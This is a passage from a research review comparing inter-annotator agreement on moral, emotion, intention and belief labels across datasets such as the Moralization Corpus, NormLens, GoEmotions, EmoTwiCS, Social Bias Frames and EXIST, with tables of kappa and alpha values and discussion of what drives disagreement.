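When both tasks are put in comparable terms, annotators still disagreed more about whether an event was moral than about which moral category it belonged to. On the same assumption, if one annotator considered an event moral, a second had about a 63% chance of agreeing. Once an event counted as moral, two annotators had about a 78% chance of choosing the same category.

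### Training, expertise and shared definitions

A narrowly defined task produced higher agreement on a yes-or-no moral question than the news study did. Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025) collected 11,503 German passages for *The Moralization Corpus* from sources such as parliamentary debates, court reports and letters to the editor. Each passage contained at least one word associated with morality. Annotators decided whether the passage moralised, meaning that it used a moral value to justify a demand. For example, a writer who calls on everyone to give up meat because animals suffer is moralising, but a report that researchers have gathered data on child poverty is not, even though most readers consider child poverty bad. Two annotators with a background in linguistics, working from a checklist and examples, reached a kappa of 0.71.

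This procedure was reliable but missed many moralising passages. Three experts later reviewed the test-set passages that the first round had classed as neutral and identified another 278 as moralising. As a result, 45% of the test set is labelled moralising, compared with 18% of the rest of the corpus, which did not get this extra review. An expert had already settled the first two annotators' disagreements, so both annotators had probably missed many of the 278, and such shared omissions raise kappa.

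Becker and colleagues also compared annotators with different amounts of experience. Three experts, who had worked on the project for between one and more than two years, and two student assistants, who had worked on it for a few months, judged the same 150 passages using the same detailed instructions. The students labelled 23–24% of the passages as moralising, while the experts labelled 38% on average. The experts also agreed with one another more than the students did, as measured by both kappa and PABAK. At least four of the five annotators agreed that a passage moralised in 22% of cases and that it did not in 57%. They split three to two on the remaining fifth.

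The researchers' explanation is that the project's concept of moralising is broader than the everyday one and that people gradually learn it as they work. This is plausible, but it also means that the experts' agreement may not extend to people outside the team, a concern that fits Artstein and Poesio's warning about long-term collaborators. Even the experts' labels differed from those in the corpus, which, after several rounds of review, classes 73 of the 150 passages (49%) as moralising. The comparison is also small, with only one pair of students.

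In 2018, Weber and colleagues found that more detailed training barely changed how reliably people coded moral content. Trager and colleagues trained their annotators for two months, and most kappas were still low. However, their figures cannot show whether the training worked, because most of the moral concerns were rare in their corpus and they had no untrained group for comparison.

These results are hard to reconcile with Röttger and colleagues' experiment, in which long guidelines greatly raised agreement on hate speech, unless training and guidelines do different things. Annotators who are taught a theory of morality learn what loyalty or purity means, but not how to label a sarcastic remark about a politician's church attendance. Long guidelines can include rulings on such cases, and people who work together for a year settle them one by one. If this explanation is right, agreement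 rises as annotators share more decisions about borderline cases, however they acquire them. None of these studies tested this directly. A test would give one group more theory and another more rulings on hard cases, then compare agreement in the two groups on new texts.

### Verdicts on acts

Datasets of moral verdicts ask annotators what they themselves think of an act. In *Reading Books is Great, But Not if You Are Driving!*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2023) paired photographs with actions to build the NormLens dataset. They used a language model to propose the pairs, seeking actions that are normally fine but wrong in the setting shown, such as reading a book at the wheel. Five people judged each of about 2,200 situations as wrong, okay or physically impossible, and explained their answers.

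The annotators were unanimous on 934 situations, or 42%. They gave two different answers on 1,049 and all three answers ("wrong", "okay" and "impossible") on 230. Much of this agreement and disagreement was about whether the action was possible, rather than whether it was moral. In 397 of the unanimous cases everyone said the action was impossible, and in 727 of the cases with two answers, one of the two was "impossible". Annotators directly disagreed about morality, with one saying "wrong" and another "okay", in 552 situations, a quarter of the total.

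Excluding every situation that any annotator called impossible leaves 859 cases, and the annotators were unanimous on 63% of them. Unanimity among five people is a stricter test than agreement between two. If each person independently departs from the usual answer one time in ten, any two will agree 82% of the time, but all five will agree on only 59% of situations. The 63% figure is therefore compatible with quite high agreement between pairs. Han and colleagues do not report a chance-corrected coefficient, so their result cannot be compared directly with the kappas above.

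A review step in the data collection probably made the answers look more uniform than they were. Another worker read each judgement with its explanation and marked "I agree" or "I do not agree", and the researchers kept only the judgements that the reviewer accepted. They wanted to remove nonsensical explanations, such as that reading at the wheel is okay because reading is always good. But a reviewer who thinks an act is wrong may also reject a sensible explanation of why it is okay, and reviewers are more likely to disagree with minority verdicts.

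ETHICS, a 2021 benchmark of everyday moral scenarios, discarded scenarios on which annotators did not agree well enough, so high agreement on the remaining ones is little evidence of how often people disagree. Scruples, from about the same time, keeps the spread of votes that members of an online forum cast on one another's real conflicts. Its stories come from people who wanted a ruling on a dispute, so as a sample of everyday acts they are biased towards disagreement.

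Annotators can agree very closely when the acts are described briefly and the scale comes with a rubric. For *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prepared 229 one-line descriptions in the form "A person who ...". Most came from published psychology studies, but the researchers added 80 to include more acts of extreme virtue and extreme wrongdoing. Three annotators labelled the descriptions independently, using written rubrics. Alpha was 0.895 for which of five moral foundations an act concerned, and 0.948 for its place on a five-step scale from extreme wrong to extreme virtue.

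The design explains much of this agreement. A one-line description leaves no doubt about tone or what happened, and the added acts spread the ratings towards the ends of the scale, which tends to raise alpha. The agreement is not spurious, though, and it suggests that people who share a rubric can rank a theft, a small favour and a rescue in nearly the same order.

Agreement weakened when people had to weigh acts against each other. In a second study, 25 participants compared pairs of people, each described by two acts from the same pool. In five of the comparisons, one person had performed an act of extreme virtue and a minor wrong, and the other had performed two minor good deeds. Participants were divided over which person was morally better. People can agree closely on how good or bad individual acts are and still disagree about the person who performed them.

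### The figures together

| Source | What annotators judged | Type of question | Annotators | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Whether an online text is sexist or misogynistic | Verdict under guidelines | 43 crowd workers, up to 23 per text | Alpha 0.02 |
| Khursheed and colleagues | Whether a speech contains hostile, benevolent or any sexism | Reading | 2 researchers | Kappa 0.30, 0.27 and 0.34 |
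| Lei and colleagues | Whether a news event carries a moral judgement | Reading | 5 trained students | Mean kappa 0.53 |
| Lei and colleagues | Which of ten moral categories applies | Reading | 5 trained students | Mean kappa 0.72 |
| Becker and colleagues | Whether a passage moralises | Reading | 2 people with a background in linguistics | Kappa 0.71 |
| Trager and colleagues | Which moral concerns a Reddit comment expresses | Reading | At least 3 of 5 trained students | Kappa mostly low, PABAK medium to high |
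| Twitter corpus, as described by Nguyen and colleagues | Which moral concerns a tweet expresses | Reading | At least 3 trained annotators | PABAK medium |
| Han and colleagues | Whether an act in a pictured setting is wrong | Own verdict | 5 people | Unanimous on 42% of situations |
| Zhang and colleagues | Which moral foundation an act concerns | Reading under a rubric | 3 people | Alpha 0.895 |
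| Zhang and colleagues | How virtuous or wrong an act is | Verdict under a rubric | 3 people | Alpha 0.948 |

The rows meet few of the conditions for a fair comparison, so comparisons within a single study are better evidence about which features of a moral label make it hard for annotators to agree on.

### Thin terms, implied judgements and own verdicts

Moral philosophers call words like "wrong" and "good" thin terms because they only evaluate, and words like "cruel" and "loyal" thick terms because they also describe. Annotators might agree more on thick terms, since they can look for the described feature in the text. This fits the results from Lei and colleagues, whose annotators agreed less on whether there was any moral judgement, which is close to a thin question, than on whether the judgement concerned harm, cheating or something else.

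The Reddit corpus offers a more indirect test. When Trager and colleagues trained a language model called BERT on the labels, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) was 0.39 for thin morality and 0.51 for purity, even though models usually predict common labels better than rare ones. Thin morality was the most common moral label, assigned by majority vote to 2,414 comments, compared with 323 for purity. Annotators may have applied the thin label less consistently, or comments about purity may contain more distinctive words. BERT scored lower still, at 0.37, on a thick category, proportionality, which is the idea that people should get what they deserve.

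Sexism labels also complicate the expected pattern. "Sexist" is already a thick term, and "hostile" and "benevolent" add more description, but Khursheed and colleagues report slightly lower kappas for these two types than for sexism of any kind. Their annotators had to decide whether each type was present in every speech, whereas annotators in the news study chose a category only for events already counted as moral. Extra description seems to help people sort moral content they have already found, but there is little sign that it helps them find it.

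Agreement appears to depend more on whether the judgement is explicit. In the German corpus, 53% of the demands in moralising passages are explicit. Becker and colleagues selected 31 passages that at least four-fifths of the human annotators, and at least four-fifths of the runs of several language models, had labelled moralising. Of these, 25 (81%) contained an explicit demand. The contrast may be weaker for people alone, because the models' labels helped determine the selection and models often miss implicit demands. But people also have to infer implicit demands. A complaint that women still earn less than men contains no instruction, so annotators must supply one (pay them equally) before they can say that the writer is demanding anything.

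News articles contain many such unstated judgements. In 70 of the articles that Lei and colleagues used, earlier researchers had already marked the events about which somebody expressed an opinion. In those articles, 57% of the events that the new annotators considered moral had no opinion marked. In a similar case elsewhere in the dataset, Donald Trump says that the time for "empty talk" is over. The new annotators labelled the talk as cheating, while earlier annotators had not counted the passage as opinionated. Neither group was necessarily careless, since Trump criticises politicians who talk and don't act but doesn't say in that sentence that they did wrong.

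The difference between annotators' own verdicts and readings is the hardest of the three to see in these figures. The one large set of own verdicts has no agreement coefficient, and the highest agreement in the table is on a verdict, although annotators followed a rubric to reach it. Two of the experiments described earlier, by Sap and colleagues and by Röttger and colleagues, asked different questions about the same texts. In both, replacing a question about workers' own reactions with a more detached one changed raw agreement by two percentage points or less. Röttger and colleagues also added long guidelines for one group, which raised raw agreement by about 20 points.

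## Agreement on emotion, intent and belief

Agreement on mental-state labels varies about as widely as agreement on normative ones. Four students labelled the emotions in the same customer-service tweets and reached a kappa of 0.88 for gratitude but about zero for curiosity. Judging whether a customer is curious rarely involves moral convictions, so annotators can disagree strongly about labels without disagreeing about values.

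### Twenty-seven emotions, from gratitude to grief

For *GoEmotions*, 82 native English speakers from India labeled short Reddit comments without seeing the author's name or the forum. Demszky and colleagues asked them which emotions the writer expressed, so the labels record the annotators' interpretations. Annotators could choose more than one of 27 emotions if they were reasonably confident about each, and they chose "neutral" if they were not certain of any. Three or five people judged each comment, and at least three of them agreed on at least one label for only 31% of comments.

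The researchers calculated Cohen's kappa for each emotion using two randomly drawn answers per comment. Kappa ranges from 0.095 for grief to 0.749 for gratitude. It is 0.25 or lower for about half the emotions and exceeds 0.4 only for gratitude, love, amusement and admiration.

*EmoTwiCS* (Labat, Demeester and Hoste, 2023) applies the same 27 emotions to 9,489 Dutch Twitter dialogues between customers and telecoms, transport and airline companies. Four trained students each labelled about a quarter of the dialogues, and all four labelled a shared sample of 400, which contained 539 customer tweets. The table compares some of the emotions. The word score is a z-score for how strongly a word is associated with an emotion on Reddit, and scores above 3 count as highly significant.

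| Emotion | Most strongly associated word on Reddit | Kappa, Reddit | Kappa, customer tweets | Share of all labels, customer tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | thanks (75) | 0.75 | 0.88 | 8.2% |
| Love | love (76) | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.5% |
| Amusement | lol (66) | 0.47 | 0.33 | 1.4% |
| Admiration | great (42) | 0.47 | 0.46 | 1.2% |
| Curiosity | curious (22) | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.7% |
| Optimism | hope (45) | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.9% |
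| Annoyance | annoying (14) | 0.19 | 0.42 | 17.0% |
| Nervousness | nervous (8) | 0.14 | 0.12 | 1.1% |
| Grief | died (6) | 0.10 | Never used | 0.0% |

Rarity explains only some of the low kappas. On Reddit, admiration is 30 times as common as grief, but annoyance has a low kappa there even though it is fairly common. In the customer tweets, love makes up only 0.5% of the labels but has one of the highest kappas.

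Demszky and colleagues suggest that emotions with strong verbal markers tend to have high agreement, while those with weak markers may depend on context that the annotators did not have. "Thanks" is a fixed formula for expressing gratitude, so an annotator can apply the label without imagining the writer's state of mind. If a writer reports only that her dog died last week, the annotator has to decide whether the sentence expresses grief, sadness or nothing in particular. High agreement on gratitude therefore shows that people recognise thanks, but not that they can tell who is grateful, since people also thank one another out of politeness.

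A word is less useful for identifying an emotion if it fits several. "Sorry" is associated with both remorse and sadness on Reddit, because people use it to apologise and to console. Annotator agreement (kappa) is 0.36 for remorse and 0.34 for sadness.

The link between words and agreement is partly a product of the method, because the word scores come from the same annotators' labels, and inconsistent labelling weakens the association between an emotion and any word. The scores also tend to rise with the number of comments, which favours common emotions. The Dutch results give the explanation some independent support, because gratitude again has the highest agreement by a wide margin. At least one student marked gratitude in about 60 tweets, and on average 3.3 of the four students did so in each.

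Agreement on curiosity was far lower in the Dutch sample than on Reddit. At least one student marked it in about 16 tweets, but two students almost never marked the same tweet. This is probably because customers often ask companies questions. From its wording alone, "When does the next train leave?" could count as curious, confused or neutral. Agreement on annoyance was higher than on Reddit, perhaps because complaints are routine in customer service and because the students had training and could read the whole dialogue.

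The choice of labels also affects these figures. After two pilot rounds on 5,000 comments, Demszky and colleagues dropped boredom, doubt, heartbreak, indifference and calmness, which annotators rarely chose or disagreed on. They acknowledge that this partly explains the agreement in the final data. A list of emotions taken straight from a psychology textbook would probably have produced lower average agreement.

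They also looked for combinations of emotion labels that rise and fall together in the answers of separate groups of annotators. They found 27 distinct combinations, as many as there are emotions, all highly statistically significant. This suggests that annotators' use of the labels has a shared structure, even for the less reliable emotions. However, in a dataset this large, even weak agreement can be highly significant, so the result is compatible with a kappa of 0.1.

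### What happens when similar emotions are merged

The Dutch students reached an alpha of 0.48 across all 28 labels, with partial credit for overlapping answers. Part of this agreement comes from a simpler first decision, whether a dialogue showed any emotion, on which their kappa was 0.69. If it showed none, every customer tweet in it was automatically labeled neutral. Neutral made up 40% of all labels in the shared sample.

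Labat and colleagues then merged the labels into nine groups, which raised alpha to 0.62. The joy group combines joy, love, admiration, amusement, excitement and approval. Its kappa is 0.69, although none of the six labels exceeds 0.48 on its own. The students often agreed that a customer was pleased but disagreed about which pleasant emotion to name.

Merging did not always improve agreement. Fear had a kappa of 0.33 alone and 0.20 when combined with nervousness. The overall gain may also be slightly overstated, because the researchers formed the groups after seeing which labels occurred together in the same sample. They also moved seven rare or unreliable labels, including curiosity and confusion, into the neutral group, which removes disagreement from the figures but doesn't mean the students agreed about those emotions.

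### Positive or negative, emotional or neutral

Annotators agree more on whether an emotion is positive or negative (valence) than on its arousal or its dominance, meaning how much in control the person seems to feel. The Dutch students rated each emotion from 1 to 5 on all three, and alpha was 0.63 for valence, 0.51 for arousal and 0.19 for dominance. The gap in agreement between valence and arousal was far wider among Du and Hoste's students, who rated YouTube clips from the text alone.

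Annotators also agree most on valence and least on dominance when they rate photographs. In *Context Based Emotion Recognition using EMOTIC Dataset* (Kosti, Alvarez and colleagues, 2020), crowd workers rated people in photographs on scales from 1 to 10. The average standard deviation among workers judging the same person was 1.04 for valence, 1.57 for arousal and 1.84 for dominance. These figures do not correct for chance, so they would also be low if workers gave nearly everyone a similar score.

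Annotators can disagree even on a general question, such as whether a sentence is emotional or neutral. Troiano and colleagues asked three students to judge this from their own viewpoint for 700 sentences from blogs, newspapers, fiction, television and other sources. Fleiss's kappa was 0.34. All three students agreed that 304 sentences were emotional and 88 were neutral, and they split on the remaining 308.

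The students also rated how strong each emotion was and how confident they felt. On 11 sentences, for example, one student saw emotion and another did not. The student who saw emotion gave 10 of the 11 the lowest intensity and never reported the highest confidence. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how strong an emotion must be to count.

Troiano and colleagues tried to remove these borderline cases by counting a sentence as emotional for a student only if she had rated its intensity at the maximum. The number of unanimous sentences rose from 392 to 626, but only seven of the 626 were unanimously emotional. Almost all the added agreement came from making "neutral" the usual answer, and the kappa calculated from the new counts is 0.30, slightly lower than before. Requiring maximum confidence instead of maximum intensity gave 486 unanimous sentences and a kappa of about 0.40, a modest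 improvement.

### Attributing feelings to people in photographs and conversations

For *EMOTIC*, the photograph dataset, workers saw a person marked in a picture and chose from 26 categories to describe what that person seemed to feel. Kosti and colleagues distinguish this from the viewer's own reaction. For example, a viewer who supports the winning team can see that the losing athlete is sad and still feel happy.

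Five workers judged each person in the part of the dataset used to measure agreement, and the average Fleiss's kappa was about 0.3. The researchers calculated a coefficient for each category on a single picture and then averaged the results. The usual method pools all the items first, so this figure is only roughly comparable with the others. The researchers also barred workers who gave unacceptable answers on control pictures and discarded their labels, which removes careless work but may also remove some sincere disagreement. On the other hand, the task was hard, because more than a quarter of the people had faces that were partly hidden or blurred.

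Annotators of conversations have more information to work with. For *AttuneBench*, Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) collected 200 conversations in which people talked to a chatbot about subjects such as debt, friendship and religion. The participants tagged their own changes of mood using a list of 20 feelings. In a pilot on seven of these conversations, three annotators read the transcripts and tried to predict the participants' tags. One of the three had been the participant in one of the seven conversations. Comparing the predictions with the participants' tags tests validity, but the annotators' agreement with one another can be measured separately.

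On average, two annotators shared 22.5% of all the different tags that either of them had used. This measure counts only exact matches, so "nervous" and "jittery" are a complete mismatch. It also doesn't correct for chance agreement, and the pilot reports no kappa for emotion. The kappas it does report, 0.38 to 0.51, are for how the participant wanted the chatbot to behave, such as whether it should ask a follow-up question.

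### Four patterns behind the disagreement

Öhman and colleagues looked for patterns in disagreements about emotion in the labels for *The Old Man and the Sea*, *GoEmotions* and the English part of BRIGHTER. The three annotators of Hemingway's novel were all women in their mid-twenties, native English speakers and members of the same research group. They read the whole book before they began. Alpha for each emotion was still between 0.09 and 0.28.

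Some of this disagreement comes from overlapping categories. The two annotators who labelled most of the book put the same emotion first for 42% of passages, but they shared at least one emotion for 62%. When one chose anger, the other chose disgust 2.4 times as often as she usually did. The first annotator also often marked anger and disgust together, which suggests that the passages contain both or that the two labels overlap in meaning.

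When the first annotator chose fear, the second chose anticipation 1.5 times as often as usual, but each annotator combined the two labels less often than chance would predict. They seem to have treated fear and anticipation as alternative descriptions of the same passage. For example, a reader could say that an old man waiting for sharks dreads them or that he expects them. For one passage that the first annotator labelled as anticipation and fear, the second left the main field empty and wrote "pessimism" in the notes. The recorded labels differ, although the annotators may have understood the passage in much the same way.

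In BRIGHTER, where annotators rated every emotion separately, happiness and social warmth occurred together 2.5 times as often as expected, while anger and happiness occurred together only a fifth as often as expected. Allowing only one label would force annotators who saw both happiness and warmth to choose between them, and so create disagreement.

Annotators also differ in how readily they apply labels. To measure this in *GoEmotions*, Öhman and colleagues compared the number of emotions each annotator chose with the average for others who judged the same comments. Half of the 76 annotators with enough data were between 0.12 labels per comment below that average and 0.10 above it. A few chose many more labels than others did, including one who chose nearly two extra per comment. These differences can't be explained by some annotators receiving more emotional comments, because each comparison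 used the same comments.

Öhman and colleagues then checked how annotators treated neighbouring emotions, such as anger and annoyance or sadness and grief. After adjusting for how many labels each person generally used, they found that some people combined one pair more than expected while keeping another apart. This suggests that people draw the boundaries between emotions in different places. The evidence is weaker than that for differences in the number of labels people used, because chance alone would produce some variation, especially for a rare emotion such as grief.

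Blanks can also look like disagreement. The novel's third annotator left most passages blank. Her agreement with the first annotator, measured on a scale from 0 to 1 without correction for chance, was 0.08 over the whole book and 0.39 on the 184 passages she labelled. The higher figure may overstate their agreement because she apparently labelled passages that were easier to judge. The other two annotators also agreed more with each other on these passages (0.49, compared with 0.38 overall). In *GoEmotions*, annotators could mark a comment as too unclear to label. They did so in 1.6% of answers overall, but individual rates ranged from zero to 12.6%.

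In BRIGHTER, annotators disagreed about twice as much on whether fear was present (0.46) as on whether anger was (0.22), on a measure that is zero when everyone gives the same answer. Part of this difference may only reflect how common each emotion is. Disagreement about an emotion's strength varied much less, from 0.17 for happiness to 0.22 for sadness.

Disagreement about whether an emotion is present overlaps with disagreement about how strong it is. If one person rates a text 0 for fear and another rates it 1 out of 3, they count as disagreeing about presence, but their ratings are as close as a 1 and a 2. Troiano and colleagues' results suggest that this is common, because the student who saw an emotion that others missed usually thought it was weak.

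These patterns do not prove why annotators chose their labels. Öhman and colleagues note that an annotator who has just picked anger may find disgust easier to think of, but nobody varied the order of the choices to test this. The patterns do show that a low coefficient can have several causes. If three annotators give fear two votes and anticipation one, one annotator may have seen both emotions, another only fear and the third none, or two may have seen only fear and the third only anticipation.

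### The emotion figures together

| Source | What annotators judged | Type of question | Annotators | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demszky and colleagues | Which of 27 emotions a Reddit comment expresses | Reading | 3 or 5 of 82 people | Kappa 0.10 to 0.75, by emotion |
| Labat and colleagues | Which of the same emotions a customer's tweet expresses | Reading | 4 trained students | Alpha 0.48 overall, kappa 0.00 to 0.88 by emotion |
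| Labat and colleagues | Valence, arousal and dominance of the tweet | Reading | 4 trained students | Alpha 0.63, 0.51 and 0.19 |
| Du and Hoste | Valence and arousal of a video clip, from its text | Reading | 4 students | Alpha 0.64 and 0.01 |
| Öhman and colleagues | Which of 8 emotions a passage of Hemingway expresses | Reading | 3 research assistants | Alpha 0.09 to 0.28, by emotion |
| Troiano and colleagues | Whether a sentence is emotional | Own verdict | 3 students | Kappa 0.34 |
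| Kosti and colleagues | Which of 26 emotions a person in a photograph feels | Attribution | 5 crowd workers | Kappa about 0.3, averaged over pictures |
| Lubrano and colleagues | Which of 20 feelings a chatbot user reported | Attribution | 3 people | 22.5% overlap, no kappa |

BRIGHTER has no row because Öhman and colleagues calculate no chance-corrected coefficient for it. The table gives little support to the guess that people agree more about mental states than about morals. Its highest value, for gratitude, is below the alpha of 0.95 that three annotators reached when they used a rubric to rate how virtuous or wrong acts were. Its lowest values are close to the 0.02 that crowd workers reached on sexism. The table doesn't support the opposite conclusion either, because these studies differ in all the ways that make coefficients hard to compare. The table also covers only emotion, which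 may be harder or easier to label than intent or belief.

### Intentions that annotators supply themselves

For several datasets about intent, annotators invented a plausible motive. Event2Mind (2018) contains short descriptions of everyday events, and annotators wrote why the person might have acted and how those involved might feel. For ATOMIC (2019), annotators answered more types of question about each event, such as what the person needed to do first. In another 2018 project, Rashkin and colleagues had annotators go through short stories line by line and describe each character's motives and emotional reactions. Some answers were free text and others were categories from psychological theories.

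Calculating kappa for free-text answers requires first deciding which answers count as the same. Suppose the event is "Maria takes the stairs" and three annotators write "to get some exercise", "to stay fit" and "because the lift is broken". The first two clearly belong together. It is less clear whether the third disagrees with them, because the description is compatible with all three and there is no real Maria whose actual motive could settle the question. If the aim of the dataset is to collect likely reasons for acting, a variety of answers may be desirable.

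Inferring likely motives for imaginary people is a different task from deciding whether a real commenter meant to offend. A real commenter either meant to or didn't, so annotators who give incompatible answers can't all be right. Agreement on the first task would therefore be weak evidence of how well annotators identify real people's motives. The story dataset's categories are easier to compare with emotion labels, but its annotators could follow a character from line to line, whereas annotators of Reddit comments saw a single comment.

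### Beliefs that a speaker commits to

Datasets about belief often record how committed a speaker is to a claim. For FactBank (2009), annotators judged whether a source in a news report, such as the reporter or someone quoted, presents each event as certain, probable or possible, and whether the source says it happened or didn't. In "The minister said the talks had probably failed", the minister presents the failure as probable, while the reporter takes no position on the talks.

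The CommitmentBank (2019) uses short passages from real texts and conversations. Each passage ends with a sentence containing a claim that follows a verb such as "know" or "think" and falls within a negation, question, conditional or similar construction. Annotators rate how certain the speaker is that the claim is true on a seven-point scale. For example, someone who says "Tom doesn't know that the shop has closed" normally believes that it has closed, while someone who says "Tom doesn't think that the shop has closed" may or may not believe that it has.

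In both datasets, words such as "know" and "probably" give annotators explicit cues, much as "thanks" does for gratitude. Annotators can identify what a speaker is committed to without knowing whether she is sincere, because a liar commits herself to the claim she wants others to believe. The labels therefore describe what the text conveys more than what the speaker privately believes.

FactBank has separate categories and detailed rules, while the CommitmentBank has a graded scale, so their agreement coefficients would not be comparable even if annotators found the two tasks equally easy. Comparing either coefficient with a kappa for anger or grief would not show whether beliefs are easier to recognise than emotions.

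### Stories that settle what a character believes

Theory-of-mind tests check whether a person or machine can work out what someone else believes. In a typical item, Anna puts her keys in a drawer and leaves the room. While she is away, Tom moves them to a shelf. The test-taker must say where Anna will look for them first.

Anna saw the keys go into the drawer, but she was not there when Tom moved them, and nobody told her. If people keep believing what they last saw until they learn otherwise, Anna must believe that the keys are still in the drawer. The writer decides what each character saw and can therefore fix the correct answer before anyone labels the item. Some test sets use a program that generates the stories and works out the answers.

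People who read such an item carefully should nearly always agree, and a wrong answer usually means that the reader lost track of the story or thought of something the writer hadn't intended. For example, a reader might suppose that Tom always puts keys on the shelf and that Anna knows this. Writers avoid such complications by leaving out the characters' habits and history. High agreement then confirms that the item is clear but, as with invented moral scenarios, doesn't show how often people would agree about real cases.

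Text collected from existing sources rarely shows what its author knew. If someone comments "Great, another on-time train" under a news story about rail delays, she is probably being sarcastic, but her train may have been on time. To tell which, a reader would need to know when she wrote, which line she uses and how she usually talks. *GoEmotions* did not give annotators even the name of the forum, though it would have answered some questions of this kind.

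More context does not guarantee agreement. The annotators of Hemingway's novel had read the entire story, and there were no further facts about the old man to discover. They still reached an alpha of at most 0.28, perhaps because Hemingway seldom names what his characters feel. The comparison with Anna's keys is imperfect, since that task concerns belief and this one concerns emotion. A closer test would use two versions of the same story, one that states what a character has seen and felt and one that leaves readers to infer it.

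## Moral and mental-state labels given to the same texts

Some dataset builders asked the same annotators for both moral and mental-state labels on the same texts. This removes differences in the annotators' training and care, and in how the builders found the texts. If annotators agree less on one question, the cause is probably the question itself, its answer options or how often the answer is yes.

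Four such datasets have published agreement figures for both a normative label and an intention label. Intention is the only mental state in this comparison, so the result may not carry over to emotion or belief.

### Offensive posts and the intent to offend

For *Social Bias Frames*, three crowd workers judged each of the 44,671 posts for offensiveness and apparent intent. They agreed 75% of the time on intent (alpha 0.46) and 76% of the time on offensiveness (alpha 0.51).

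The offensiveness and intent labels can differ on the same post. One post complains that Korean artists have unpronounceable names, and its final labels are "offensive" and "not intended". The two labels apply about equally often, to 44.8% and 43.4% of posts, so rarity cannot explain the lower alpha for intent. Chance in the choice of posts is also an unlikely explanation, because in a sample this large it would typically move either alpha by less than 0.01. That estimate ignores chance in which workers took part, which could matter more if a few people labelled a large share of the posts.

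The gap between intent and offensiveness may still be smaller than it looks. With 75% agreement and 43.4% of posts labeled positive, the general formula gives a coefficient of 0.49 for intent, compared with 0.51 for offensiveness. Rounding alone does not explain why the published alpha for intent is only 0.46.

Workers had three possible answers about offensiveness (yes, maybe, no) and four about intent (yes, probably, probably not, no). Counting four answers separately lowers the agreement expected by chance, which would raise alpha for the same 75% agreement, so the extra option does not by itself explain the lower alpha. However, the options may have changed what doubtful workers chose. A worker who slightly suspected that a post was offensive could express this only by choosing "maybe", which the corpus's builders later counted as yes, but one who slightly suspected intent could choose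 "probably not", which they counted as no.

The wording of the offensiveness question matters more. Sap and colleagues found a much lower kappa when they asked workers whether a post offended them than when they asked whether it could offend anyone. If *Social Bias Frames* had asked the first question, agreement on offence might well have been lower than agreement on intent.

### Sexist memes and what their authors meant

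EXIST, a series of shared tasks on detecting sexism in social media, also has annotators judge authors' intentions. *Human-Centered Multimodal Fusion for Sexism Detection in Memes* (Arcos, Rosso and Gomis-Vicent, 2026) describes the 2025 EXIST training set of 3,984 memes in Spanish and English. Six people annotated each meme. Fleiss's kappa was 0.282 for whether a meme was sexist and about 0.19 for the author's intention.

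In this dataset, annotators labelled a meme's "intention" as "direct" if the meme itself expresses or promotes sexist ideas, and "judgemental" if it portrays or condemns sexism. A meme mocking a manager who asks women to make the coffee would be judgemental. Annotators did not have to decide whether a meme's author wanted to hurt anyone.

Answers to the first question are not purely moral verdicts either. *AI-UPV at EXIST 2023* (Magnossão de Paula, Rizzi and colleagues, 2023) describes the version for tweets, which counts a tweet as sexist if it is sexist itself, describes a sexist situation or criticises sexist behaviour. An annotator could therefore answer yes for a tweet she wholly approved of.

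The answer about intention also depends on the answer about sexism. In the 2023 data, a dash replaces the intention label when an annotator did not consider a tweet sexist. Researchers can count the dash as another answer or leave it out, and this choice can change the measured agreement a great deal. Suppose four of six annotators consider a meme sexist and call it direct, while the other two see no sexism. Only 7 of the 15 pairs of annotators agree about intention if the dash counts as an answer, but if it is left out, all six pairs among the remaining four annotators agree.

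If the dash is counted as a label, raw agreement on intention cannot exceed raw agreement on sexism, because annotators who disagree about sexism automatically disagree about intention too. Leaving the dash out removes this limit, but then only annotators who saw sexism are counted, and fewer of them may remain for the disputed memes. A kappa of 0.19 is hard to interpret without knowing whether the dash was counted.

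Tied votes suggest a smaller difference between the two questions. Votes on sexism tied for 614 memes, or 15% of the total. Among the 2,003 memes that a majority considered sexist, votes on intention tied for 292, also 15%. The comparison is rough because fewer than six people may have given an intention for a meme, and the number of votes affects how often ties occur.

Arcos and colleagues also recorded how long 16 other people looked at the memes before responding. The average was 13.7 seconds for memes labelled as not sexist, 15.8 for direct sexism and 17.6 for judgemental sexism. Perhaps viewers needed extra time to work out that an author was condemning what the meme showed. But the memes may also have differed in length or complexity, and individual times varied widely within each group.

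### Datasets with more agreement about intent

In two other datasets, annotators agreed more about intent than about the normative labels. *Six Attributes of Unhealthy Conversations* (Price, Gifford-Moore and colleagues, 2020) presents labels for 44,355 short comments from the website of the Canadian newspaper *The Globe and Mail*. At least three crowd workers judged each comment, and the researchers added up to two more when the first answers were too divided.

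| Question | Share of comments labelled positive | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Does the comment have a place in a healthy online conversation? (positive = no) | 7.5% | 0.26 |
| Is it needlessly hostile? | 2.5% | 0.36 |
| Is its intention to insult, antagonise, provoke or troll other users? | 4.7% | 0.39 |

If individual workers used each label about as often as it appears in the final data, a second worker would agree about 42% of the time when a first worker judged that a comment was meant to provoke, and about 32% of the time when the first judged that it had no place in a healthy conversation. The label with the lowest alpha is the most common of the three, so rarity does not explain this gap.

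Quality control may explain part of it. One comment in every seven was a test with a known answer, and Price and colleagues removed workers who scored below the required 78% on these tests, along with all their earlier answers. The tests used clear examples of qualities such as hostility and sarcasm, but very few covered the question about healthy conversation, partly because the researchers wanted workers to use their own discretion. The procedure therefore removed people with unusual ideas about provocation more often than people with unusual ideas about healthy conversation.

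Hostility is a fairer comparison with intent, since the tests were meant to cover both. The two alphas differ by only 0.03. Price and colleagues also compared single workers with the combined judgement of the others, using a score on which 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Workers scored 0.76 on hostility, 0.71 on intent and 0.62 on healthy conversation. By this measure, agreement was higher on hostility than on intent, and still lowest on the broad question about healthy conversation.

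Ziems, Vigfusson and Morstatter (2020), in *Aggressive, Repetitive, Intentional, Visible, and Imbalanced*, found a much wider gap in tweets they collected to study cyberbullying. Three crowd workers labelled each of 6,897 tweets. Fleiss's kappa was 0.42 for harmful intent, 0.23 for aggressive language and 0.18 for cyberbullying.

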